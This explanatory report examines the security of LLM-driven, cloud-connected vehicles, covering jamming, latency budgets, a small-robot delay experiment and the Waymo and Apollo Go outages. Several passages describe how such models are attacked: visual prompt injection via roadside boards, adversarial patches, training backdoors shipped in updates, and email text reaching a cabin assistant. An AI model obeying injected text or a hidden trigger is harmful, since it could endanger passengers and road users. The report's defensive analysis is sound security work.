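# Security of cloud-connected, LLM-driven vehicles against jamming, false information and hacking

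## How language models are used in vehicles and what they need from the cloud

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text and produces its output one word-piece at a time. In cars, an LLM may interpret a traffic scene, recommend a manoeuvre or talk with a passenger. For driving, most developers choose models that take images as well as text. Such a model is called a vision-language model if it answers in text, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model if it also outputs a driving path or control commands.

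An LLM-driven vehicle is one in which an LLM's output influences the driving, whether the model runs onboard or in the cloud, meaning on remote servers that the vehicle reaches over the internet. This includes a robotaxi that follows a path generated directly by a model, and a family car whose voice assistant picks the destination while separate software steers. It does not include a car whose assistant only changes the music.

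*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the appeal of using LLMs in vehicles with a passenger who says, "I do not want my friends to wait for me." The passenger wants a faster trip but has named no speed, and conventional driving software cannot turn the remark into one. Cui and colleagues also expect LLMs to handle rare situations better because the models can draw on general knowledge. The drawbacks are that an LLM typically needs seconds to process text and sometimes produces false statements, or hallucinations. A large model runs fastest on a server, but communicating with the server also takes time. Where carmakers run the model varies by function, and its location determines which connections an attacker can usefully target.

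### Four roles for the model

Language models are used most directly as onboard driving models. Such a model takes camera video, the vehicle's recent motion and sometimes a text instruction, and outputs a path that other software in the car converts into steering and braking. NVIDIA (2026) documents this in detail for Alpamayo, its family of openly downloadable VLA models. An Alpamayo model outputs the vehicle's planned position for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, 64 points in all, and a written explanation of the manoeuvre.

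Carmakers train a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a large Alpamayo model, a technique called distillation, and install the smaller model in cars instead of the published ones. The largest published model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA offers it for development work in the cloud. In NVIDIA's own measurement, it used more than 70 gigabytes of memory with seven cameras, while the company's Thor computer for vehicles has 64. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2026, Potter described European robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's Hyperion computers in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. Carmakers can pair these computers with Alpamayo software or their own. None of the projects was yet running as a full commercial service.

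The Chinese carmaker XPENG is further along. It began the full rollout of the latest version of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). The model keeps 30 seconds of road history and predicts how surrounding traffic will move up to six seconds ahead. Sia (2026) explains in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that an ordinary vision-language model needs several seconds for a single run on the Orin-X, an earlier NVIDIA chip. To fit its model into older cars, XPENG condenses the camera images before they reach the language part of the model and tunes the software to the chip, and it puts the gain at up to 40-fold. XPENG still classes the product as a supervised system, so a human driver has to watch the road.

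Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, has published a research model of this type called EMMA. Cui and colleagues list it as a version of Google's Gemini that outputs actions and paths and was evaluated on recorded driving data. That evaluation does not show whether Waymo uses EMMA in its commercial fleet.

A cloud adviser is a model on a remote server that recommends manoeuvres but does not operate the controls. The framework of Cui and colleagues can use a model on a server or in the car. The model receives a written description of the scene ("A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead"), the passenger's instruction, standing rules from the developer, a record of the passenger's preferences and feedback on earlier driving. It returns a short program and its reasons. If the passenger says "hurry", the program might raise the target speed. A separate component, the executor, runs the program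 on the vehicle. The executor matters for security because a developer can make it reject a speed or a lane change regardless of the model's reasons.

The examples of this role come from research. Cui and colleagues list Talk2Drive, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn spoken requests into driving code. Its developers tested it on a real car. Because GPT-4 runs on servers, every request needed a connection. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed case, LeapVAD, which combines two smaller models with GPT-4 and reaches GPT-4 over the internet. Fernandez and colleagues tested LeapVAD in a simulator.

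The cabin assistant replies aloud to passengers and sends commands to whatever vehicle functions the maker has opened to it. XPENG and Tesla have built theirs in nearly opposite ways. XPENG's assistant, Master Agent, processes speech on a dedicated chip inside the car and can change what the car does within seconds. CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026) reports that it will find a safe spot and pull over on request. A Chinese newspaper report, 吴 (2026), *小鹏第二代VLA大模型迎来首次重大升级 AI开始理解"时间"*, likewise describes it as connecting the cabin to the driving system, with spoken commands to stop at the roadside or park nearby.

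Tesla's assistant is Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) gives its size as 1.5 trillion parameters and says it is separate from Tesla's driving system. Drivers can set the navigation through Grok, and since September 2026 some subscribers in North America can also have it send email and place orders, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (2026). With Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD engaged, an early tester could order a coffee by voice, and Grok would submit the order and route the car to the shop. Grok did not steer, but it set the car's destination, which is enough to make this an LLM-driven vehicle. In July 2026 IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported that Tesla was working on a closer link, in which drivers could give spoken instructions to FSD itself,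 such as a request to turn left at the next stop sign, but had set no official launch date.

In its fourth role, the model writes or reads messages between vehicles. It receives the vehicle's view of the scene and messages from other vehicles. It then produces either a message, such as a plain sentence saying the vehicle intends to merge, or an interpretation for the vehicle's own planning. It can run in the car or in roadside equipment. It influences driving indirectly, since a message from one car can lead another to yield or brake. *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), a survey from the University of California, San Diego, treats language models in cooperating vehicles as a growing research direction, but there is no production car to cite as an example.

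### The vehicle-to-cloud loop

A vehicle that gets driving advice from a language model in the cloud needs a radio link while it drives. Its sensors capture the scene, and software in the car prepares a version of it to send. A cellular link, using the same kinds of modem and base station as phones, carries that version to a server that runs the model. The server sends back the model's answer, which the vehicle's software accepts or discards.

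The amount of data a car must send to the cloud depends on how the designer divides the work between the two. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) compares three ways to do this in an analytical model of New York City, with no road test. In the first, the car uploads its raw sensor data, which takes 50 to 200 megabits per second after compression for a car with six cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) and radar. In the second, the car runs the early stages of image processing itself and uploads features, the numerical summaries that a neural network passes from one stage to the next, at 10 to 25 megabits per second. In the third, the car does even more of the work and sends only a query about the scene.

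Parsa and colleagues put the upload speed that a 5G user experiences at 10 to 50 megabits per second, so raw video would fill or exceed the capacity of most connections even without an attack. Features fit, at least until many cars share one base station, but extracting them requires more computing power in the car. For a VLA, raw upload needs an onboard processor of 5 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), while feature upload needs 550. The whole loop must also finish within 100 milliseconds for immediate control, or 300 if an onboard system handles emergencies.

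Where processing is split between the vehicle and the cloud affects security as well as bandwidth. If the vehicle sends raw video, an engineer can replay it after an incident to see what the server received. Features are arrays of numbers that nobody can check by eye. A text query is readable but omits most of the scene, so the server has little to check it against if the onboard description is wrong.

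Cars that drive without a cloud adviser still use connections, as the systems above show.

| System | Role and status | Where the model runs | What needs a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPENG VLA | Onboard driving model; production cars, supervised | Chips in the car | Software updates |
| XPENG Master Agent | Cabin assistant; production cars | Its own chip in the car | Not speech processing; other functions unclear |
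| Distilled Alpamayo models | Onboard driving model; first production cars expected about now | NVIDIA computer in the car | Not the path itself; the rest depends on the carmaker |
| Tesla's Grok | Cabin assistant; production cars | xAI's servers | Every conversation |
| Talk2Drive | Cloud adviser; research car | OpenAI's servers | Every request |

Tesla states that Grok requires either the company's Premium Connectivity data plan or a stable Wi-Fi connection, and that xAI processes the conversations. CleanTechnica reports that XPENG's cars process speech on board, but does not report whether place search, maps or live traffic work without a signal. A passenger who asks for a restaurant by its type of food would seem to need at least one of them. Outsiders also cannot easily learn which model a car contains. Fernandez and colleagues base their attack scenario on the assumption that makers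 typically do not disclose this.

A function's capabilities may also change after the vehicle is sold. According to Tesla's help text, the beta version of Grok issued no commands to the vehicle, but by September 2026 drivers were using it to set routes and cabin temperature. A security assessment of the beta version would not cover the later one.

### One roadwork scene, from camera to wheels

A hypothetical car combines all four roles, which no product described above does. It approaches roadworks on a two-lane road, where cones close its lane and a worker with a hand-held sign directs traffic through the oncoming lane.

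An attacker can interfere with a vehicle's cameras without network access. Dirt or glare on a lens blocks the view, and an object by the road can mislead the model. The object might be a board with readable text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called visual prompt injection. It might also be an adversarial patch, a printed pattern with no readable instruction, computed to make a vision model misread the scene.

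Meanwhile the car works out where it is by satellite positioning, in which a receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of signals from GPS or similar satellites. These signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. It can also imitate them so that the receiver accepts false signals as real, which is called spoofing. Spoofing could make the car calculate that it is on a parallel road, where the map shows no roadworks.

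A roadside unit at the site announces the lane closure in a V2X message, a radio message between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or a network. *Security in Collaborative Driving* describes the two main technologies for sending these messages. Dedicated short-range communications, based on a relative of Wi-Fi, sends them directly from sender to receiver, while cellular V2X can send them directly or through the mobile network. An attacker could jam the channel, broadcast a false closure for an open road, or take over the roadside unit and broadcast the false closure from it.

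All of this feeds the onboard driving model, which outputs a path that slows the car before the cones. The radio links offer no direct way to alter the model, but an attacker could do so during training or through software updates, the new programs and model versions that a maker's server sends to its cars. XPENG delivered its autumn driving model as such an update, so even a car that can drive with no signal received its model over a connection. If an attacker controls the update service, or has planted a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) during training, the car receives the faulty model through the normal update channel. Checking that an update really comes from the maker catches a forged file but not a flaw that was in the maker's own model from the start.

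Suppose a road worker's gestures are ambiguous, so the car uploads features from its sensor data to a cloud adviser, which recommends waiting and then using the oncoming lane. An attacker could block this exchange by jamming the cellular link. Falsifying the messages from outside is harder if the car and server encrypt their traffic and verify each other's identity, but an attacker who took over the server would bypass both protections.

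At this point a passenger feels sick and asks the cabin assistant to pull over. If the assistant runs on a server, it relies on the same modem as the adviser, so jamming could cut off both at once. The assistant also gives attackers another way in, because an assistant that reads email takes in text from strangers. Whether that text could lead to a driving command depends on how the maker has separated the assistant from the driving functions.

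The car stops short of the cones and calls for remote assistance. A person at an operations centre looks at the camera images and confirms a route or suggests another. This is most useful when nobody sits behind the wheel. XPENG's robotaxi recently began road tests of that kind, after obtaining a remote-testing permit in Guangzhou, according to 吴. The human helper depends on the cellular link as much as the cloud adviser does, and sees only what the link delivers. Someone who controlled the operations centre's computers could give the car false guidance in the helper's place.

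Finally, the driving computer sends commands to the steering and brakes. In many cars, these commands travel over the CAN bus, wiring shared by the car's control units. An attacker who has taken over one control unit may be able to delay genuine commands by flooding the bus with messages. The attacker may also be able to send false commands that other units accept as real, because a traditional CAN message contains no proof of who sent it. The language model's output cannot prevent this, because the false commands enter after every check on the model's path.

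### Availability, integrity and authenticity

Security engineers describe an attack's damage by the property it destroys. Availability means data or a service reaches the vehicle in time to be useful. Integrity means nobody has altered the data without authority. Authenticity means the data comes from the source it names. Work on V2X usually adds confidentiality, which matters for a car that uploads street video and private conversations, but a leak does not by itself change how the car drives.

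Jamming attacks availability. False information attacks integrity if someone alters a genuine message on its way, and authenticity if someone invents a message and sends it under another's name. Compromise means an attacker's unauthorised control of a vehicle computer, a cloud service or a model, and it can destroy any of the properties, depending on how the attacker uses that control. For example, an attacker inside a cloud service could switch it off, alter its records or send messages in its name.

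A car can still go wrong when its data is unaltered, on time and from the right source. An image of a deceptive board at roadworks meets all three conditions, because the information was false before the car's own camera recorded it. A hallucinated recommendation from a healthy server can also meet them, with no attacker involved. Encryption and signatures protect data between sender and receiver, but they cannot show whether the content is true.

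An attacker who has hacked the cloud adviser could make its server send the car a message that the oncoming lane is clear when a lorry is coming. The message would arrive promptly and unaltered, with the server's valid digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce). This attack involves both compromise, because the attacker controls the server, and false information, because the car receives a false message. Both terms are needed because the same message could be sent without the server being compromised. If an impostor without the server's key sent it, the signature check would reject it. If the server sent it because another vehicle had falsely reported an empty road, the signature would be valid, but there would be no intruder on the server to find.

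Whether bad advice comes from an impostor, a false report or a hacked server hardly matters for the car's immediate safety. If the car's own cameras or radar detect the lorry, it should disregard the advice whatever the source. The operator, however, must respond differently to each. It can discard an impostor's messages, but after a false report it needs to search for the vehicle that sent it. If a server has been hacked, the operator must take it off the network, revoke its keys and find out what advice it sent to other cars. *Security in Collaborative Driving* warns that one compromised component can spread errors to many vehicles in this way.

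## Jamming, delay and outage: losing the connection to the cloud

An attacker who cannot break into the cloud adviser's server may still be able to stop its advice from reaching the car. Connections also fail every day without an attacker. The two cases can look identical to the vehicle's software, which sends a request and receives the answer late or not at all.

### Jamming and the faults that resemble it

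Suppose the car at the roadworks sends a query about whether it can use the oncoming lane and has no reply two seconds later. Someone may be jamming the base station's signal. Jamming means only deliberate interference, but a faulty rooftop amplifier can have the same effect by accidentally leaking energy onto the modem's frequencies.

Congestion can slow a connection even when the signal is strong and free of interference. When many phones and cars share one base station, each waits longer for its turn to send. Flooding is deliberate congestion, caused by sending a network or server more traffic than it can process. A jammer has to be within radio range, but an attacker can flood a server from another country, and the slowdown affects every car that uses that server.

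To delay packets deliberately, an attacker must control some point on the route between car and server. The attacker holds the packets there and later releases them unchanged. Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to read the packets. An ordinary outage might begin with a power cut at a base station, a cable cut by a digger or a faulty software release on the server.

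Jamming, delay and outage overlap in practice. Modern radio links respond to noise by sending fewer bits at a time and adding more error correction, so a jammer too weak to break a connection slows it instead. To the car's software, this resembles ordinary network congestion, though the modem's signal measurements may help distinguish them.

The cause does affect how long the disruption lasts and how many cars it reaches. A car can drive out of range of a roadside jammer, but a failed server affects the whole fleet wherever the cars are.

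### Jammer power and signal power at the receiver

A radio transmission spreads out as it travels. In open space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's power at the receiver by the wanted signal's power there gives

(Pj/Ps) × (ds/dj)²

where Pj and Ps are the powers that the jammer and the wanted transmitter send out, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver.

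A 1-watt jammer 50 metres from a car produces a signal there 2.5 times as strong as that of a 40-watt base station 500 metres away. The base station transmits 40 times the power, but it is ten times as far away, which weakens its signal 100 times as much. The two signals would be equally strong if the jammer were about 79 metres away. A car passing a roadside jammer at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) would spend about five seconds within that distance, whereas a jammer in a vehicle travelling alongside could stay with the car.

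The formula assumes that both transmitters radiate equally in all directions. A base station concentrates its power towards the area it serves, which can multiply its effective strength many times. Buildings may also shield the car from either transmitter. In cities, received power usually falls faster than the inverse square of the distance, which favours the closer transmitter.

A link can still work at a ratio above one. A slow connection with heavy error correction can work with a signal weaker than the noise, but a fast one needs a signal many times stronger than the noise. Under partial jamming, a car that uploads video would therefore lose its connection to the cloud well before a car that sends a short text query.

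A jammer close to the car interferes with the signals the car receives. This can also stop the car's uploads, because a cellular modem normally sends data only after the base station has assigned it a slot, and the car may not receive that assignment. Interference at the base station would affect every car in the cell, the area that the station covers.

### Cellular, V2X and satellite links compared

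The same calculation gives very different results for the car's three kinds of radio link because the legitimate transmitters differ greatly in power and in distance from the car. The table is based on general properties of these radio systems, not on tests with LLM-driven cars.

| Link | Wanted transmitter | What jamming removes | What softens the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular | Base station: tens of watts, from hundreds of metres to a few kilometres away | Cloud adviser, remote assistance, any server-based cabin assistant | Another frequency band, base station or network operator |
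| Direct V2X | Another car or a roadside unit: usually under a watt, within a few hundred metres | Warnings from other vehicles and from roadworks | The car's own cameras and radar |
| Satellite positioning | Satellites about 20,000 km away | Position and precise time | Wheel and motion sensors, matching the camera or lidar view to a map |

Cellular links have the most alternatives, since a modem can often change to another band or base station. They also carry the most functions.

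Direct V2X radios share a narrow band around 5.9 gigahertz, so they have little room to switch frequency to avoid jamming. But each car repeats its short broadcasts several times a second, so losing one matters little. Interference also shortens the range of V2X before blocking communication entirely. The signal from a car 20 metres ahead is much stronger than the signal from one 200 metres ahead, so its messages stay readable longer as interference grows. V2X could not replace a lost cellular link, however. Parsa and colleagues point out that its bandwidth is small compared with what a car needs to run its driving model on a server.

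Satellite positioning signals are by far the easiest to jam. If the 40-watt transmitter in the example were a satellite 20,000 kilometres up, the signal from the 1-watt jammer at 50 metres would arrive about four billion times stronger. Satellites aim their antennas at the Earth, and receivers can recover a signal far below the noise by searching for a code they know in advance, but these advantages together make up for far less than a factor of billions.

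A car that loses satellite positioning can still reach its cloud adviser but can no longer send it an exact position. The car can estimate its position from wheel and motion sensors, with an error that grows as it drives, or correct the estimate by comparing camera images with a stored map. Jamming the satellite frequencies can also degrade V2X without interfering in the V2X band, because cars report their own positions in V2X messages and direct V2X radios often take their timing from satellites.

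### What a delay costs in metres

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 7.5 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds and 150 metres during a delay of 5 seconds. Braking firmly from that speed on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 64 metres to stop. If a driver-assistance system waited five seconds for permission to brake, the car would travel more than twice its braking distance before it began to slow.

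Few designers would build a car that has to wait for a server's response before it brakes. If the onboard driving model slows for the cones, the 150 metres are only the distance the car covers before it receives the adviser's lane recommendation. Converting time to distance therefore measures the effect of a delay only for decisions that the car leaves to the server.

Delay can also make good advice wrong. Suppose the car has stopped at the roadworks, and the server correctly finds that the oncoming lane is clear. If its reply arrives five seconds late, a lorry approaching at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) is 70 metres closer than it was in the images the server used. Checking the server's signature won't reveal the problem, because the reply is unaltered and the signature is valid. The car can protect itself by checking when its cameras recorded those images and discarding advice that is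 too old, provided that car and server agree on the time.

### How much delay the cloud loop can absorb

A language model uses up much of the available time before any network problem begins. The 100-millisecond budget for immediate control that Parsa and colleagues use comes from a car that plans ten times a second. In their analytical model, they divide each cycle into nine delays. For a VLA whose car uploads features, the main values are:

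| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Recording the scene | 5 |
| Processing in the car before upload | 5 to 8 |
| Waiting for a turn to upload | near 0, to more than 50 in a crowded cell |
| Radio transmission of the upload | 0.1 to 4 |
| Transport from base station to server | 0.5 to 10 |
| Waiting for a free processor | near 0 to 5 |
| Running the model | 145 |
| Returning the answer | 1 to 2 |
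| Safety checks and commands to the car's controls | 3 |

Running the model therefore takes longer than the whole 100-millisecond budget. Decoding, the stage at which the model produces its output piece by piece, takes about 114 milliseconds, and a faster radio link would not shorten it. Parsa and colleagues assume that the model produces 16 word-pieces of reasoning and 17 steps of driving path. The processor has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again for each one, which means reading 15.6 gigabytes per word-piece and 22.9 gigabytes per step. The total is about 639 gigabytes, which takes 114 milliseconds to read at the sustained speed they assume for NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 server processor, of 5,600 gigabytes a second.

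Parsa and colleagues checked 432 combinations of network generation, work split, fleet size and usage for a VLA in 2026. None met the 100-millisecond budget, while 293 met the 300-millisecond budget for cars with an onboard fallback. They expect the fixed delays alone to drop below 100 milliseconds in 2027 as memory gets faster. These delays depend heavily on how engineers build the model. They estimate that storing the model's numbers at lower precision would halve the decoding time to about 57 milliseconds, and that a model that generates the whole path at once would need only tens of milliseconds.

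The fixed delays in the table add up to about 160 milliseconds, which leaves about 140 of the 300 milliseconds for the network. An attacker who added 150 milliseconds to the round trip, a delay people would hardly notice on a phone call, would make every answer late. A smaller vision-language model that takes 58 milliseconds to run fits the 100-millisecond budget, but with less than 30 milliseconds to spare.

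By the same arithmetic, an advisory model that generates 500 word-pieces of reasoning would take about 1.4 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 42 metres. Such a model can only advise on decisions that can wait, and another 150 milliseconds of delay would make little difference to those decisions.

The amount of data matters as much as the time. Parsa and colleagues assumed a continuous upload of 100 megabits per second for raw sensor data, 25 for features and 3 for a scene query. The query is the easiest to get through a damaged link, but the car then needs an onboard processor of 2,900 TOPS, while 3,000 would be enough to run the entire model without a server. Designing the cloud service to work over poor connections therefore saves little onboard hardware.

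The figures from Parsa and colleagues also show why congestion tends to arrive suddenly. They assume a 5G cell with 50 megahertz of bandwidth at 5 bits per second per hertz, so all its cars share 250 megabits per second. A car's features for one cycle total 2.5 megabits, which take 10 milliseconds to send in an empty cell. The average extra wait is that time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the cell's capacity in use. With five cars uploading features, ρ is 0.5 and the extra wait is 10 milliseconds. With nine cars it is 90 milliseconds, and with ten the cell can no longer keep up. Their full model is slightly stricter, because cars that transmit at the same time also interfere with one another.

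A weak jammer has much the same effect as extra cars. If four cars share the cell, the formula gives an extra wait of about 7 milliseconds. If interference then halves the cell's capacity, each upload takes twice as long and ρ doubles to 0.8, so the extra wait rises to 80 milliseconds. That wait takes up more than half of the 140 milliseconds, even though no connection has broken.

New York would reach that point without any attack. If one car in ten were automated and 45% of those were on the road at once, each cell would have about ten on average, and Parsa and colleagues note that the busiest cells may carry three to five times the average load. They count a configuration as workable only if no more than one answer in 100,000 is late, which at ten answers a second still allows one late answer in just under three hours of driving. They conclude that regulators should require an onboard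 fallback, and observe that current US federal guidelines are implicitly based on a vehicle that carries everything it needs.

### A small robot driven from a server

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested what happens when a vehicle has no such fallback. At West Virginia University, they drove a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, around an indoor-scale track with three stop signs and a traffic light. Their setup used no language model. The robot sent camera images to a workstation that stood in for the cloud. The workstation used the YOLOv8 object detector to detect signs, lights and vehicles, a second network to find the lane, and a simple controller to calculate the speed and turning rate to send back.

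The researchers used software, not jamming, to add a delay of 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds to the connection or to discard 0.5%, 2% or 5% of its packets. The test was closed-loop, so each late command changed what the camera recorded next. The results at the three stop signs were as follows.

| Condition | First stop sign | Second stop sign | Third stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
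| 100 ms delay | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 150 ms delay | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 250 ms delay | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 0.5% packet loss | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| 2% packet loss | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| 5% packet loss | Stopped | Missed | Missed |

Al Islam and El-Wakeel write that the robot obeyed all three signs at 0.5% packet loss and that violations began at 150 milliseconds of delay or 2% loss. But in their results table, reproduced here, the robot missed the third sign at 0.5% loss. They also write that violations at intermediate levels were concentrated at the later signs, which fits the packet-loss results but not the 150-millisecond delay, where the robot missed all three. With only one outcome recorded for each sign, it is hard to know how much the results would change if the test were repeated. The table supports a sharp change somewhere between 100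 and 150 milliseconds of delay, but the threshold for packet loss is uncertain.

The robot's steering deteriorated along with its stopping. At 100 milliseconds of delay or 0.5% packet loss, it strayed slightly near corners, and at 150 milliseconds or 2% it swung from side to side. At 250 milliseconds or 5%, it left its lane and failed to complete laps. Packet loss probably worsened the steering partly by causing delay, because the connection used TCP, an internet protocol that resends lost packets and holds back later data until they arrive.

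The experiment does not establish 150 milliseconds as a limit for real cars. A robot of this size covers only centimetres in that time, so the missed stops probably had more to do with how its controller handled late commands than with the distance travelled. A full-size car moves much further during the same delay, but it would normally have onboard software to keep it in its lane. The experiment does show that a vehicle can drive past a stop sign that its detector has correctly identified.

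Al Islam and El-Wakeel also altered the camera images on the server, using full knowledge of the detector. The strongest alteration cut the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) from 0.73 to 0.22, and its recall (the share of real objects it found) from 0.68 to 0.15. They measured this on a set of test images, separately from the network faults. Their suggestion that the two problems make each other worse is plausible, but no driving test supports it.

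### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, although nobody had attacked them.

Waymo (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause, in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. From about 5 p.m., there were far more of these requests than usual. The workers fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections until a worker answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

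Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, which is two minutes or more during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a public statement from the week of the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

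KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing in March, reports that people had to retrieve 62 cars. It also refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops. There were 829 cars in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences, listing 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Suspending the service did not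 clear the streets, because the cars already on the road still had to return to base.

One entry does not fit neatly with Waymo's timeline. At 2:20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation and had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Waymo told the Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the blackout. The backlog that built up at 5 p.m. came too late to explain this obstruction, but the car may have been there for a reason other than dark signals, so both statements can be true.

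According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the blackout had also knocked out cellular networks, and several experts thought at the time that the cars might have lost contact with their remote helpers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about three possible causes: the wireless links were down, the cars rejected the advice they received, or the company had no good system for sorting more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's later explanation, a backlog of requests, is closest to the third. The company gave this explanation on the record to a regulator, but it is not the finding of an independent investigation. The filing does not mention lost cellular service, so it remains unclear whether some cars also had connection problems.

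If the explanation is right, this was a failure of availability even though the network worked, because the remote workers received the cars' requests but the answers came too late. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote workers for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waiting times for human help, much like delays in a crowded radio cell, stay short until demand approaches capacity and then rise steeply. In this case, one event had caused hundreds of cars to send the same request at the same time.

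Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark traffic signals, and its staff receive an alert when such requests suddenly increase.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stalled on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer puts the number at 100 or more in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of the traffic around them.

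The only official explanation is "system failure", a preliminary judgment the police gave while the investigation continued. Several details suggest a problem with the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car had stopped on an elevated ring road. About half an hour after it stopped, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with the servers than suffered a fault in the driving software, because so many had stopped at once.

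Zhu's reasoning is sensible, but it is an outsider's inference. A faulty software update or an incorrect command from the server could also stop many cars at once. Some later reports state the theory as fact. For example, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, but gives no source.

Passengers' experiences with the emergency button offer a small clue to the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger who pressed it and within seconds reached an employee, who mentioned a network fault. Another passenger, in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said that the system repeatedly cut off his calls from the button and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If a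 stranded car could carry a voice call, it probably still had radio coverage, which would make jamming or a local cellular failure less likely and a fault on Baidu's side more likely, but three passengers' recollections are not enough to establish the cause.

In early April a city transport official promised to publish the results of the investigation. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause as of 5 September. None of these accounts mentions an attack or a language model.

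The outage also affected other companies. In April the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or entering new cities. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June. By 24 July they were gradually issuing permits again, according to a second Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

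Apollo Go's own return to Wuhan was a separate event. Residents photographed its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by 3 August passengers could again order rides in three districts. Service remained patchy, and FintecDaily reports that some users in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a car.

On 16 June, while Apollo Go's Wuhan service was still suspended, the drafters of a mandatory Chinese safety standard completed the version that now goes for approval. According to 凤凰网, the standard would require an automated vehicle to determine a reasonable response with its onboard system if its connection becomes unstable or its remote assistance fails.

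## Misleading signs, text and images seen by the cameras

An attacker can influence a car without jamming its radio links or breaking into a computer by changing what stands beside the road, which may take only a printed board.

### Instructions, patterns and convincing fakes

Visual prompt injections and adversarial patches can mislead a car's model, but they would not mislead a careful person. Suppose a road worker is holding back traffic at roadworks, and a board nearby tells vehicles to drive on. The model may follow this visual prompt injection, but a human driver sees the worker and ignores the board. If the board instead carries an adversarial patch, which is a computed pattern, the driver sees only a poster, but the model may fail to detect the worker.

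Some deceptions fool human drivers as well as the car. An attacker could steal a genuine "Road closed" sign and put it on an open road. A human driver would turn round, and the car should too, given what it can see. A better model does not solve this problem unless it can check the closure against another source.

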